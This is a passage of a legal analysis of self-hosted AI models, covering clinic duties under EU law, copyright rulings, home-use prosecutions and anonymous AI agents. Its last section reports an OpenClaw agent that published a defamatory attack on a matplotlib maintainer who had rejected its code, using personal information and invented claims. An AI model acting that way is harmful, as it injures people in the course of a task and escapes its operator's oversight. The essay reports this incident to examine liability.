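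Many hosting operators promise to indemnify business customers against certain claims. Since 2023, for example, Microsoft has promised to defend customers who face a copyright claim over the output of its AI assistants, provided they leave its filters on. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that a self-hosted model may come with no such protection if its output copies someone's work or is inaccurate or discriminatory.

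In the allergy case, the clinic probably loses less than this suggests, because hosts' indemnities mostly concern copyright and their contracts usually limit what they pay for other harm. Losing the host's monitoring matters more. A host that hears about missing allergies from several clinics can repair the model for all of them, but a self-hosting clinic learns of the fault only if its own staff notice it or somebody checks the volunteer's page.

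The clinic also has to keep the server and the program that runs the model up to date. It needs to check the model file too, because some older weight formats can carry hidden code that runs when a computer opens the file.

| Task | Hosted model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a copyright claim over the output | Often the host, within limits | The clinic |
| Watching for faults and misuse | Host and clinic | The clinic |
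| Installing security updates | The host for the model, the clinic for its own computers | The clinic for everything |
| Protecting patients' data | The clinic, with the host bound by a data-processing agreement | The clinic, often with no such agreement |
| Keeping the logs of a high-risk system | Each keeps the logs it controls | The clinic |
| Checking summaries before treating patients | The clinic | The clinic |

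Cooley describes a middle option, in which another company hosts an open-weight model for the clinic. The clinic then gets a contract and support, but its patients' letters go to the hosting company. Self-hosting has the advantage of keeping confidential data in-house, which may be why the clinic chose it.

### The AI Act's duties for deployers

The clinic is a deployer under the AI Act because it uses an AI system professionally and under its own authority. Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers, but only for high-risk systems. Summarising letters is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while deciding which emergency patients to treat first is. Suppose, then, that the clinic buys a triage program that runs an open-weight model on the clinic's own server. Under Article 26, it would have to:

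- use the program according to the provider's instructions;
- put it under the supervision of people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and representative enough for the purpose, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the program, and stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities if it appears to endanger patients;
- report serious incidents immediately;
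- keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- tell its staff before it introduces the program, and tell patients that the program helps to make decisions about them.

A clinic that provides a public service must also assess the program's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, under Article 27.

Self-hosting changes some of these duties more than others. The provider of a hosted program may hold most of the logs, but the clinic controls all of them when the program runs on its own server. If the clinic builds the triage system itself from the volunteer's model, it is both the provider and the deployer. It must then write the instructions that it must follow under Article 26, and it has no separate provider to investigate faults.

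These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus has postponed Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. If a private clinic already uses a system before the relevant date, the system generally stays outside the rules until somebody significantly changes its design. *What you need to know when self-hosting LLMs* (2025), a guide by another law firm, GvW, predates the postponement and gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act applies in full.

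### Patients' data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the clinic, which cannot use the exemption for purely personal activity. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, so the clinic is the controller of its patients' letters wherever the model runs.

A host that handles the letters on the clinic's behalf is a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract between the two. Under that contract the host may act only on the clinic's instructions, must keep the letters secure and must delete or return them at the end. The GDPR also requires it to tell the clinic promptly about any data breach. When the clinic runs the model itself, this processor disappears. The lab does not replace it, because the lab never receives the letters. (An IT contractor who can read them while repairing the server would be a processor, so the clinic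 may need a contract after all.)

The clinic must now detect breaches on its own. Once it knows of one, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It will probably also need to write an impact assessment before it starts using the model, since it is using a new technology on health records. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, so a summary that omits an allergy might violate it even if a doctor notices before anyone gets hurt.

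#### A model that may have learned from unlawful data

The lab or the volunteer may have broken the GDPR by training on people's data without a legal basis. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, what such a breach means for later users of a model. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

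The clinic's duties depend largely on whether the model is anonymous. The Board considers it anonymous only if the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training material, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident, is insignificant. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make the clinic's later use unlawful, and the clinic only has to handle its own patients' letters properly.

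If the model still contains personal data, the Board expects the clinic to have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained it lawfully. The clinic should look at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. The riskier the clinic's own use, the more thorough this assessment should be.

The clinic can do some of this for the lab's original model. Even an exempt open-weight lab must publish a summary of its training content under the AI Act, and rulings by courts and regulators are often public. The volunteer's version is much harder to check. The volunteer used far too little computing power to become a provider, so nobody has to publish a summary of the extra training. The "medical text" on the volunteer's page might be textbooks or stolen patient records. The clinic can test its copy by asking about named patients, but a few answers that reveal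 no personal data would not prove that the model is anonymous. If the volunteer doesn't explain where the text came from, the clinic would be safer with the lab's version.

The Board's opinion does not bind the clinic directly, but national authorities will probably follow it. They can fine a controller, restrict its use of data and, according to the Board, even order it to delete a model. Such an order would remove the clinic's copy of the model, but not all the other copies.

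### Medical-device and discrimination law

Some of the clinic's duties come from laws that aren't specific to AI. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. A program that only stores or forwards letters isn't a medical device, but one that picks out what a doctor needs to know before prescribing might be, depending a lot on how the clinic describes its purpose.

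If the clinic has built a medical device, it may qualify for an exemption for devices that health institutions make for themselves. It then needs no outside certification, but it must still meet the general safety requirements, document the design and learn from problems in use. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs, which could be difficult if several companies sell letter-summarising software. The exemption ends if the clinic passes the device to another organisation, even a neighbouring practice.

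Discrimination law also applies to the results. Suppose the model omits allergies from its summaries of 9% of letters about patients from one ethnic minority, but only 3% of letters about other patients, perhaps because the minority patients' doctors abroad write in a different format. The EU's Racial Equality Directive covers healthcare and prohibits neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The patients need not prove that the clinic intended to treat them worse. The clinic could hardly justify the difference if checking the summaries by hand would have removed it, and it could not defend itself by saying that someone else had trained the model.

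Regulators can enforce these laws without any help from the lab. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand access to the clinic's premises and equipment. The clinic also has to keep medical records, so an inspector can compare the original letters with the summaries. It needs permission to operate too, and a regulator can take that away. England's Care Quality Commission, for instance, can suspend or cancel a provider's registration, which a clinic would fear more than most fines.

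Enforcement still has gaps, because authorities inspect few clinics in any year and an inspector who checks the server will not find a model that a nurse has installed on a private laptop. After an injury, though, the authorities have a reason to investigate and know which clinic to inspect.

### Is the model itself an infringing copy?

If the weights contain copyrighted works, the clinic might infringe copyright merely by downloading and keeping the file. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached different conclusions within a week about whether a model's weights contain such works.

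#### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that claim, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. It also dropped its claim about the pictures users generated.

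That left secondary infringement, which in English law concerns what defendants themselves do with an infringing copy, unlike the secondary liability in *Cox*. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes it as aimed at downstream dealings in infringing goods. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to show that somebody had imported, possessed or dealt in Stable Diffusion, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this.

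On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled against Getty because the model's weights are not an infringing copy and do not store one. She described them as the product of patterns and features learned in training. Getty had argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing any pictures, if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

Six weeks later, the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal. She considered the point novel, important and open to reasonable disagreement among lawyers. She refused Stability permission to challenge her separate findings of trade mark infringement, which concerned Getty watermarks on generated pictures. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*,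 and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

For now, an English clinic can download a model like Stable Diffusion without acquiring an infringing copy. If Getty wins, self-hosting could become riskier than using a foreign host. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the United Kingdom only in the downloadable version. The web version runs on servers abroad, so it would presumably not infringe. Stability could then avoid the problem by hosting the model abroad, but a clinic that ran the model on its own server would possess the weights in the course of a business.

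To be liable for secondary infringement, the clinic would still have to know or have reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy. A Court of Appeal judgment against a well-known model, or a letter from Getty, might be enough to give it reason to believe this. If the court accepts Getty's wider argument, the same risk could extend to most models trained on copyrighted works without permission.

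#### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and received recognisable versions of them. These tests did not use web search.

In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG, München I) was not persuaded by OpenAI's objection that a user can steer a model into producing almost anything. To demonstrate this, OpenAI's lawyers had given a chatbot thirteen small puzzles, such as multiplying six by six, and the answers combined into lines from two of the songs. The judges found GEMA's plain questions very different from such steering, and the lyrics too long and complex to have appeared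 by chance.

The judges concluded on 11 November that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies. Nobody could identify which weights held a particular song, but the judges considered this irrelevant. They compared the weights to an MP3 file, which counts as a copy of a recording even though compression has discarded some of the sound, and to a type of picture file that scatters its information throughout the file.

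OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while preparing training data, but did not extend it to copies that remain in the finished model, because those serve no further analysis.

The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its use of them and the resulting income, and pay damages (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The order isn't final, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

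The Munich court nevertheless ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Its order in LG München I (2026) extends to copying songs in the United States to train a model, the kind of foreign training that Getty could not challenge in England. This ruling is not final either, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the music site laut.de.

#### What the Munich ruling means for a clinic

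OpenAI hosts its models, and the court held it responsible for the copies of lyrics in them because it made the models available. The judges did not discuss people who download a model, but their reasoning about the weights does not depend on who has them. If a model contains memorised lyrics, a German clinic that saves the model to a server probably makes another copy of those lyrics. Filtering the output would prevent the lyrics from being displayed but would not remove them from the weights.

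A German court can order someone to stop infringing even if they were not careless. Damages require intent or negligence, and the court found OpenAI at least negligent because researchers had published evidence of memorisation in 2021. A clinic knows far less about its model than OpenAI knows about its own, so it would have a better defence until it receives a warning. GvW explains that a copyright owner can calculate damages from its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. Any of these should be small for a clinic that never looks up a song, and replacing the model could cost it more.

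The clinic might argue that giving up a whole model because of a few songs is disproportionate. German law expressly allows that argument against an order to destroy copies. The Munich judges did not decide whether it can also be used against an order to stop copying, and they rejected it on the facts in OpenAI's case.

The clinic may also be liable for infringing output. The court held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers to simple questions because OpenAI controlled the process, although a user who deliberately provokes an infringing answer can become responsible instead. OpenAI had both trained and operated the models. With self-hosting, the lab trains the model and the clinic operates it, and the ruling does not settle which of them has the decisive control.

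The EU's Court of Justice may clarify some of this in case C-250/25, a Hungarian dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot and news articles. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the judges. Because Google hosts Gemini, the judgment may also have little bearing on downloaded models.

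#### Can both rulings be right?

The two rulings point in different directions on the law, but the judges also had different evidence. The Munich court saw recognisable lyrics come out of the models, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. A model can memorise a famous song that appears on thousands of websites and retain nothing recognisable of an ordinary photograph. The answer may therefore depend on the model and even on the work.

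*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog *IPKat*, criticises the Munich court for relying on short fragments as evidence, such as a 25-word chorus. It argues that a model's ability to reproduce a text does not prove that the model stores the text in the relevant sense, and cites an estimate that language models store only about 3.6 bits per weight.

That estimate is a good reason to doubt that a model contains most of its training data, but not that it contains nine songs. At that rate, a model with 30 billion weights could store about 13.5 gigabytes. Uncompressed lyrics of 2,000 characters take up 16,000 bits, so nine such songs would need the capacity of only 40,000 weights. The objection about what counts as storage is stronger, and the appeal court will have to address it.

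### Would a copyright owner ever find out?

Moody (2026), in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, argues that the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive was based on the assumption that people would share material through a few large platforms that the law could control. People who run models on their own machines don't need such a platform. According to an *IPKat* post that Moody quotes, these users also no longer pay for each request or share their data with AI companies, so copyright owners learn nothing about their use through those companies.

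The argument is persuasive for output that stays on one computer. It is weaker for the claim that the model itself is a copy, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it. GEMA could prompt the volunteer's version for the same nine songs without the clinic's help. It would still have to learn that the clinic uses that version, perhaps from an employee or from a privacy notice that names the model. It could then send the clinic a warning letter and, if that failed, ask a court to order the clinic to stop. The clinic would have little reason to risk a lawsuit over a model it could replace.

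## What can the law demand of a private person running a model at home?

The private person in the example downloaded the same file as the clinic, but hardly any of the clinic's duties apply at home, because the AI Act and the GDPR both exempt purely personal activities. Criminal law still applies, so threatening the neighbour is a crime whether or not a model helped write the threats.

### Where the personal exemptions end

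The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system in a "personal non-professional activity". Someone who makes a fake video of a friend for a birthday party doesn't have to label it, but a company that put a similar video in an advertisement would. Professional use is covered even on a home computer. A freelance recruiter who ranks job applicants with a model on a home laptop is a deployer, and from December 2027 will have the duties for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether a hobbyist whose video channel earns a little from advertisements is a deployer, because the Act sets no income threshold for professional activity.

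The GDPR has a similar exemption for "purely personal or household" activity. It lets a person at home use a model to summarise family emails or sort holiday photos, even though these contain other people's data. But the EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled that the exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about fellow parishioners on a website, because an unlimited number of people could read the details. Posting a model's profile of a neighbour on a public page would fall outside the exemption for the same reason.

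Filming public space, like publishing personal data, can bring a private person under data protection law. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put up a camera after repeated attacks on his house. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and in 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that this wasn't a purely personal activity. Someone who connects such a camera to a local model that recognises passers-by would have GDPR duties even if the recordings never left the house.

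Suppose instead that the person at home has the model gather everything the neighbour has posted online and write a profile that nobody else sees. Neither ruling settles this case. If the exemption doesn't apply, the person is a controller like the clinic and must have a legal basis for the profile, tell the neighbour about it and provide a copy on request, though in practice the neighbour would probably never learn that it exists.

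The household exemption protects the user but not the companies that supply the means of handling the data. If the person had asked a hosted chatbot for the same profile, the host would still have had GDPR duties towards the neighbour, but when an exempt user runs a self-hosted model, nobody has those duties.

European rules on fake sexual images leave a similar gap. Going by its definition of a deployer, the AI Act's ban on nudification systems doesn't cover private use. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to make such images accessible to the public, but only where this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states can set stricter rules in national law.

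### United States v. Anderegg

An American appeals court ruled in August 2026 on how far criminal law can reach into the home. The government alleges that the defendant, Wisconsin software engineer Steven Anderegg, installed Stable Diffusion on his own laptop, added components to it and generated hundreds of realistic sexual images of children (Lee, 2026, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*). The government concedes that none of the images in the charges depicts a real child or can be linked to one.

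The investigation began in October 2023, when Meta reported to the CyberTipline, the American reporting centre for online child exploitation, that an Instagram user had sent such images to a minor's account. The user had explained in the same conversation that he made them with Stable Diffusion. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg, obtained a warrant and searched his home and devices. If he had not sent anything, they would probably have had no reason to investigate him.

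The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2024), alleges production between 20 October and 28 December 2023, so some of it may have come after Meta's report. Meta could close an Instagram account but had no control over a program on Anderegg's laptop.

Prosecutors brought four charges: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen, and possessing the images. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal. The other charges have not gone to trial, and the appeals court had to assume the allegations were true.

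#### The earlier cases

American law defines obscene material as sexual material that is patently offensive by community standards, appeals to a prurient interest and lacks serious value. The First Amendment doesn't protect selling or distributing it, but does protect keeping it at home, unless it was made by abusing real children.

| Case | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) | Obscene films | The state cannot punish private possession at home |
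| *New York v. Ferber* (1982) | Sexual images of real children, obscene or not | The state can ban distribution |
| *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) | Sexual images of real children | The state can punish possession, even at home |
| *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Computer-generated images with no real child, obscene or not | Congress's ban was too broad |
| *United States v. Anderegg* (2026) | Obscene AI images with no real child | The government cannot punish private possession at home |

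In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not dictate what people read or watch in their own homes. *Osborne* made an exception for images of real children because buyers support a market in abuse and the images are a lasting record of it. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the court refused to extend that reasoning to images that involve no child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene images of minors, which applies even if the minor doesn't exist. Anderegg was charged with possession under that law.

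#### The Seventh Circuit's reasoning

The full opinion, in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), begins with whether *Stanley* covers the case. The government argued that it didn't, because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. On that reasoning, *Stanley* would protect hardly anyone who runs a model at home, since nearly everyone downloads the weights. Judge Lee replied that the link to interstate commerce mainly gives Congress the power to legislate, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. He also rejected the argument that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, because that ruling depended on the home, not on what the films showed.

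The government then asked for an exception like the one in *Osborne*. It argued that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse material, and that investigators increasingly cannot tell synthetic images from real ones. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and a lower court has to follow that decision.

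The 2002 ruling could still permit a ban if the government showed a much stronger link between synthetic images and the abuse of children. Lee found that the government had only repeated its old arguments, and his own look at the research was inconclusive.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance. Lee recalled that Justices O'Connor and Thomas foresaw in 2002 that realistic computer images might make the laws on real abuse material impossible to enforce. Thomas thought the government might then be justified in restricting some lawful images. Lee also noted, though the government had not argued it, that researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image models. If synthetic images increase the demand for such training material, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all.

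That is probably the government's most promising argument, because it involves real victims. But it fits whoever collected the training images better than someone who downloaded the finished model, and Lee said the record in this case was too thin to judge it. Proof is a more immediate problem. A defendant can claim that an image of a real child came from a model, and under *Anderegg* a charge of private possession fails unless prosecutors can prove otherwise.

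Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the law revisited. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 court could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at this scale. Calvert (2026), writing on 10 November in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still calling on the Supreme Court to clarify the law. The government's usual 90-day deadline for asking the Supreme Court to review the ruling was 23 November, although an extension or a request for rehearing would move it.

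#### What the ruling leaves open to prosecution

The charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor remain. Distribution and transfer are easy to separate from private possession, since Anderegg allegedly sent the images to someone else. Production is much harder to separate when the model runs at home, because someone who generates an image and saves it produces and possesses it within a few seconds.

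The Seventh Circuit decided only the possession charge. A defendant could argue that the right to keep an image at home means little if the government can punish making it there. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to extend *Stanley* from keeping obscene material to buying, importing or transporting it, and it might treat production the same way. Anyone who took the ruling as permission to generate such images would risk a production conviction, which carries a minimum sentence of five years.

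The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It also doesn't protect images of identifiable children. The Supreme Court expressly left altered pictures of real children out of its 2002 ruling because they affect those children's interests.

### The British offence of possessing the tool

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of *Stanley* for sexual images of children. Making, possessing or distributing them is a crime there, even at home and even if they are AI-generated. Parliament has now also made it a crime to possess software for generating them.

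Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales, and the next two sections create close equivalents for Northern Ireland and Scotland. A person commits it in either of two ways:

1. They make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images, or in helping to create them.
2. They possess, supply or offer to supply a thing that someone has made or adapted for that use.

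A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, which should cover a file of weights or a small add-on. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone has generated an image with it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The Act also provides several defences, which the accused must prove. One protects people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had, such as someone who downloaded a mislabelled model. Another protects people who received the model without asking and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the intelligence agencies, and the online safety regulator, Ofcom. Ministers can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. Internet services that store users' files are separately protected if they promptly remove a forbidden tool once they know about it.

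Liability for this offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the government promises that the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. A person who keeps an ordinary image model at home is therefore safe from this charge, even if the model could produce illegal images. Models with mixed purposes will be harder to judge. If an offender combines an ordinary model with a forbidden add-on and passes on the result, a court will have to decide whether the whole file counts as adapted.

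The offence lets prosecutors charge someone who has a specialised model on a computer even if police find no images. It also covers the trade in these models. The government reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

The UK government's overview of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply nudification tools as crimes, but not possessing them. A private person who only has such a tool on a laptop would not commit those offences.

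The offence of possessing a tool for child abuse images may not be in force yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions started on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces. Under section 255, ministers set the starting date for most of the rest. The official text still marked section 72 as not in force in late August. Powell's *MOJ circular* lists further offences that the Ministry of Justice announced as being in force in November, and this one isn't among them.

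Congress might be able to pass a similar law despite *Anderegg*. *Stanley* protects what people read and watch at home, and a weights file is neither a book nor a film. Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, a purely functional file may not count as speech. Such a law would let the government punish someone for having the tool at home but not for having the images it makes. That would be an odd result, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

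### Punishing people for downloading a model

The British offence depends on a model's purpose, whereas a bill that Senator Hawley introduced in the United States in January 2025 depended on its origin. The bill, introduced just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, would have banned importing into the United States any AI technology developed or produced in China. Violators would have faced the penalties of American export control law, which for a wilful violation go up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

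The bill didn't mention downloading, but critics warned that downloading DeepSeek's weights would count as importing Chinese technology. That is a natural reading of a ban that covers intangible goods. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a download from an American repository that already had a copy. The bill dealt with importing, not possession, so people who had the weights before the ban took effect would not obviously have had to delete them.

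Congress hasn't passed it. AI Frontiers criticises later plans under which downloading an unlicensed frontier model could be a crime, and those plans would raise much the same problems.

Such a ban would cover far more harmless conduct than the British offence. A student who runs Qwen to practise Chinese, a company comparing models and a researcher looking for hidden faults in one would all be importers. Hawley's concern was that American users and money were helping a rival's AI industry, but a person who runs free weights offline sends DeepSeek neither money nor data. The hosted version of DeepSeek does send users' questions to China, so it is a much better target, and a government can block it without punishing its users.

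### How would anyone find out?

Each of these rules has some chance of enforcement without a search of anyone's home, but only when the person deals with somebody else.

| Rule | What could reveal a breach | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR duties outside the household exemption | A public post or a visible camera | A profile on a private disk |
| American law on obscene images | A message, or a file in cloud storage | Production on an offline computer |
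| British tool offence | An advertisement, a sale or a traced download | A copy from a friend's memory stick |
| Hawley's import ban | A repository's download records | A copy from someone who already had the model |

Online services do most of the detecting of abuse material. In 2023 the CyberTipline received about 36.2 million reports, of which roughly 4,700, or about one in 7,700, involved generative AI, according to *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026) from NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general. Realistic AI images were much rarer then. American services must report abuse material they know about but don't have to look for it. Britain now requires certain platforms to register with the National Crime Agency and report what they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*.

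Cloud storage can expose people who never send their files to anyone. In a pending Wisconsin case over virtual images, a report to the sheriff led to more than 13,000 files from Amazon's photo service, according to radio station WTAQ. The defendant has pleaded not guilty and argues that the First Amendment protects his possession of the images. Prosecutors have asked the judge to reject that argument.

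A company's scan of its own servers also raises fewer constitutional problems than a police search. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the use of files from a cloud storage service because the Fourth Amendment limits only government searches. The court added that the customer had agreed to such checks in the terms of service, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Dropbox Fine Print Consent Dooms Child Porn Conviction Challenge* (2026) reports that appeals courts disagree about whether small print can count as consent. Such scans don't cover a computer that sends nothing to a cloud service.

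The new Act also lets British border officers require travellers to unlock a device if the officers reasonably suspect that it contains child abuse material. Software then compares the device's files with a police database of known images in about 15 seconds. In trials with volunteers, officers got useful intelligence from 70% of the 44 devices they examined, and a third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The scan would miss a newly generated image because it isn't in the database, and the government describes no equivalent check for models. A forbidden model would normally be found only after something else had led to a full examination of the device.

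#### The privacy objection

A government could find offline use directly only by routinely inspecting private computers. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million home computers hold a forbidden model, and that a scanner recognises the model 99% of the time but wrongly flags one in a thousand computers without it. The scanner would flag 990 of the computers that hold the model and about 10,000 that don't, so more than nine in ten of the owners it flagged would be innocent. Searching for exact copies of known files would produce far fewer false alarms, but an offender could evade the search by making a trivial change to the model.

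Even a scanner that made no mistakes would search everyone's private files to find a few offenders, and a later government could expand what it searches for. *Stanley* rests partly on this concern, since the court treated freedom from unwanted intrusion into one's privacy as fundamental. People also have good reasons to use local models, such as discussing an illness or a divorce without telling a company.

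#### The case for rules that nobody can monitor

The usual reply is that most criminal law works without constant monitoring. Police don't inspect every house for stolen goods, but possessing them is still a crime, and the law applies when officers find them during another investigation. In Anderegg's case, for example, Meta reported a message, and the resulting search produced the evidence about what he had done on his own laptop.

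Rules may also deter people who are unlikely ever to be caught. Many people obey a law because it is the law, and a conviction for a sexual offence has consequences well beyond the sentence. But deterrence can fade, as it did among Swedish file sharers.

This reply is convincing for the British tool offence, because a model specialised for child abuse images has almost no legitimate use, so an investigator who finds one has strong evidence of serious wrongdoing. It is much weaker for a ban on downloading Chinese models. Very large numbers of people would break such a ban without harming anyone, and the authorities would prosecute only a few, mostly people they were already investigating for something else.

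## What happens when nobody can be identified as the operator?

Meta's report led investigators to an Instagram account, and through it to Anderegg. An AI agent can also have accounts and deal with strangers, but those strangers may be unable to find out who runs it. One person may run the agent anonymously, many people may share control, or everyone who once had control may have given it up. AI agents have already caused trouble for people who could not find the operator. The best precedents for shared control and for software that nobody controls come from cryptocurrency.

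### OpenClaw and the attack on a matplotlib maintainer

OpenClaw is free software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. Its developer, Peter Steinberger, wanted an agent that could look after his other agents, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. The software came out in November 2025 and spread rapidly (Krebs on Security, 2026). It was previously called ClawdBot and Moltbot.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw works. A program called the gateway runs on the user's machine and receives messages from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw combines each message with notes from earlier sessions and sends them to a language model. If the reply calls for an action, such as opening a web page or changing a file, OpenClaw performs it and sends the result back to the model. The user chooses the model,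 which can run on a company's servers or on the user's own. The agent's personality is set out in a text file, SOUL.md, which the agent can edit.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The proposal came from a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun and addressed a request labelled as suitable for beginners (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each change.

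The agent then published an attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words, dated 11 February. According to the copy of his first post in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the attack accused him of prejudice and fear of competition, used personal information from the internet and presented invented details as true.

For several days, outsiders knew little about the operator beyond the name of the agent's account. In his second post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that nobody had claimed the agent and that there was "zero traceability" to whoever was behind it. In his third post, republished by the AI Incident Database (2026), he used the account's public activity to show that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. That was good evidence of automation but did not identify anyone.

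The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the agent a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it was published. Their usual instructions were five to ten words long. They ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept the agent away from their personal data, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything.

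Nobody could verify this account. In the fourth post, also in the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions to attack him, 20% that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had written it while posing as an AI. These are one person's estimates, though he had studied the evidence closely. A court would care whether the operator ordered the attack, because that would be deliberate, while failing to supervise an agent is at most careless. Either way, the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared and never explained why.

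#### Who could have helped to find the operator

Several companies could probably have helped while the operator was silent. GitHub hosted the agent's account and blog. The companies that hosted the models had received its requests, and an internet provider supplied its connection.

| Party | Records it probably had | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address and the IP addresses of logins | Remove the post or suspend the account | The email address could be disposable |
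| Model hosts | Accounts, payments and the agent's requests | Match a request to an account and close it | Each host saw only part of the agent's work |
| Internet provider or server company | The customer's name and bills | Identify the customer or cut the connection | Someone first had to get the IP address from GitHub |

GitHub's terms allow automated accounts only if a human sets them up and takes responsibility for them, so the operator had probably accepted responsibility by contract. To learn the operator's name, Shambaugh could have sued an unknown defendant, as the record companies did, and asked a judge to order GitHub to hand over its records. American judges usually want evidence of a valid claim before they identify an anonymous speaker. Shambaugh would have needed to point to false statements of fact, since an insulting opinion about his motives is not defamation.

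He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then went quiet. The operator stopped the agent without anyone having to identify them, but that depended on the operator's willingness to listen.

#### Tracing an agent through its model host

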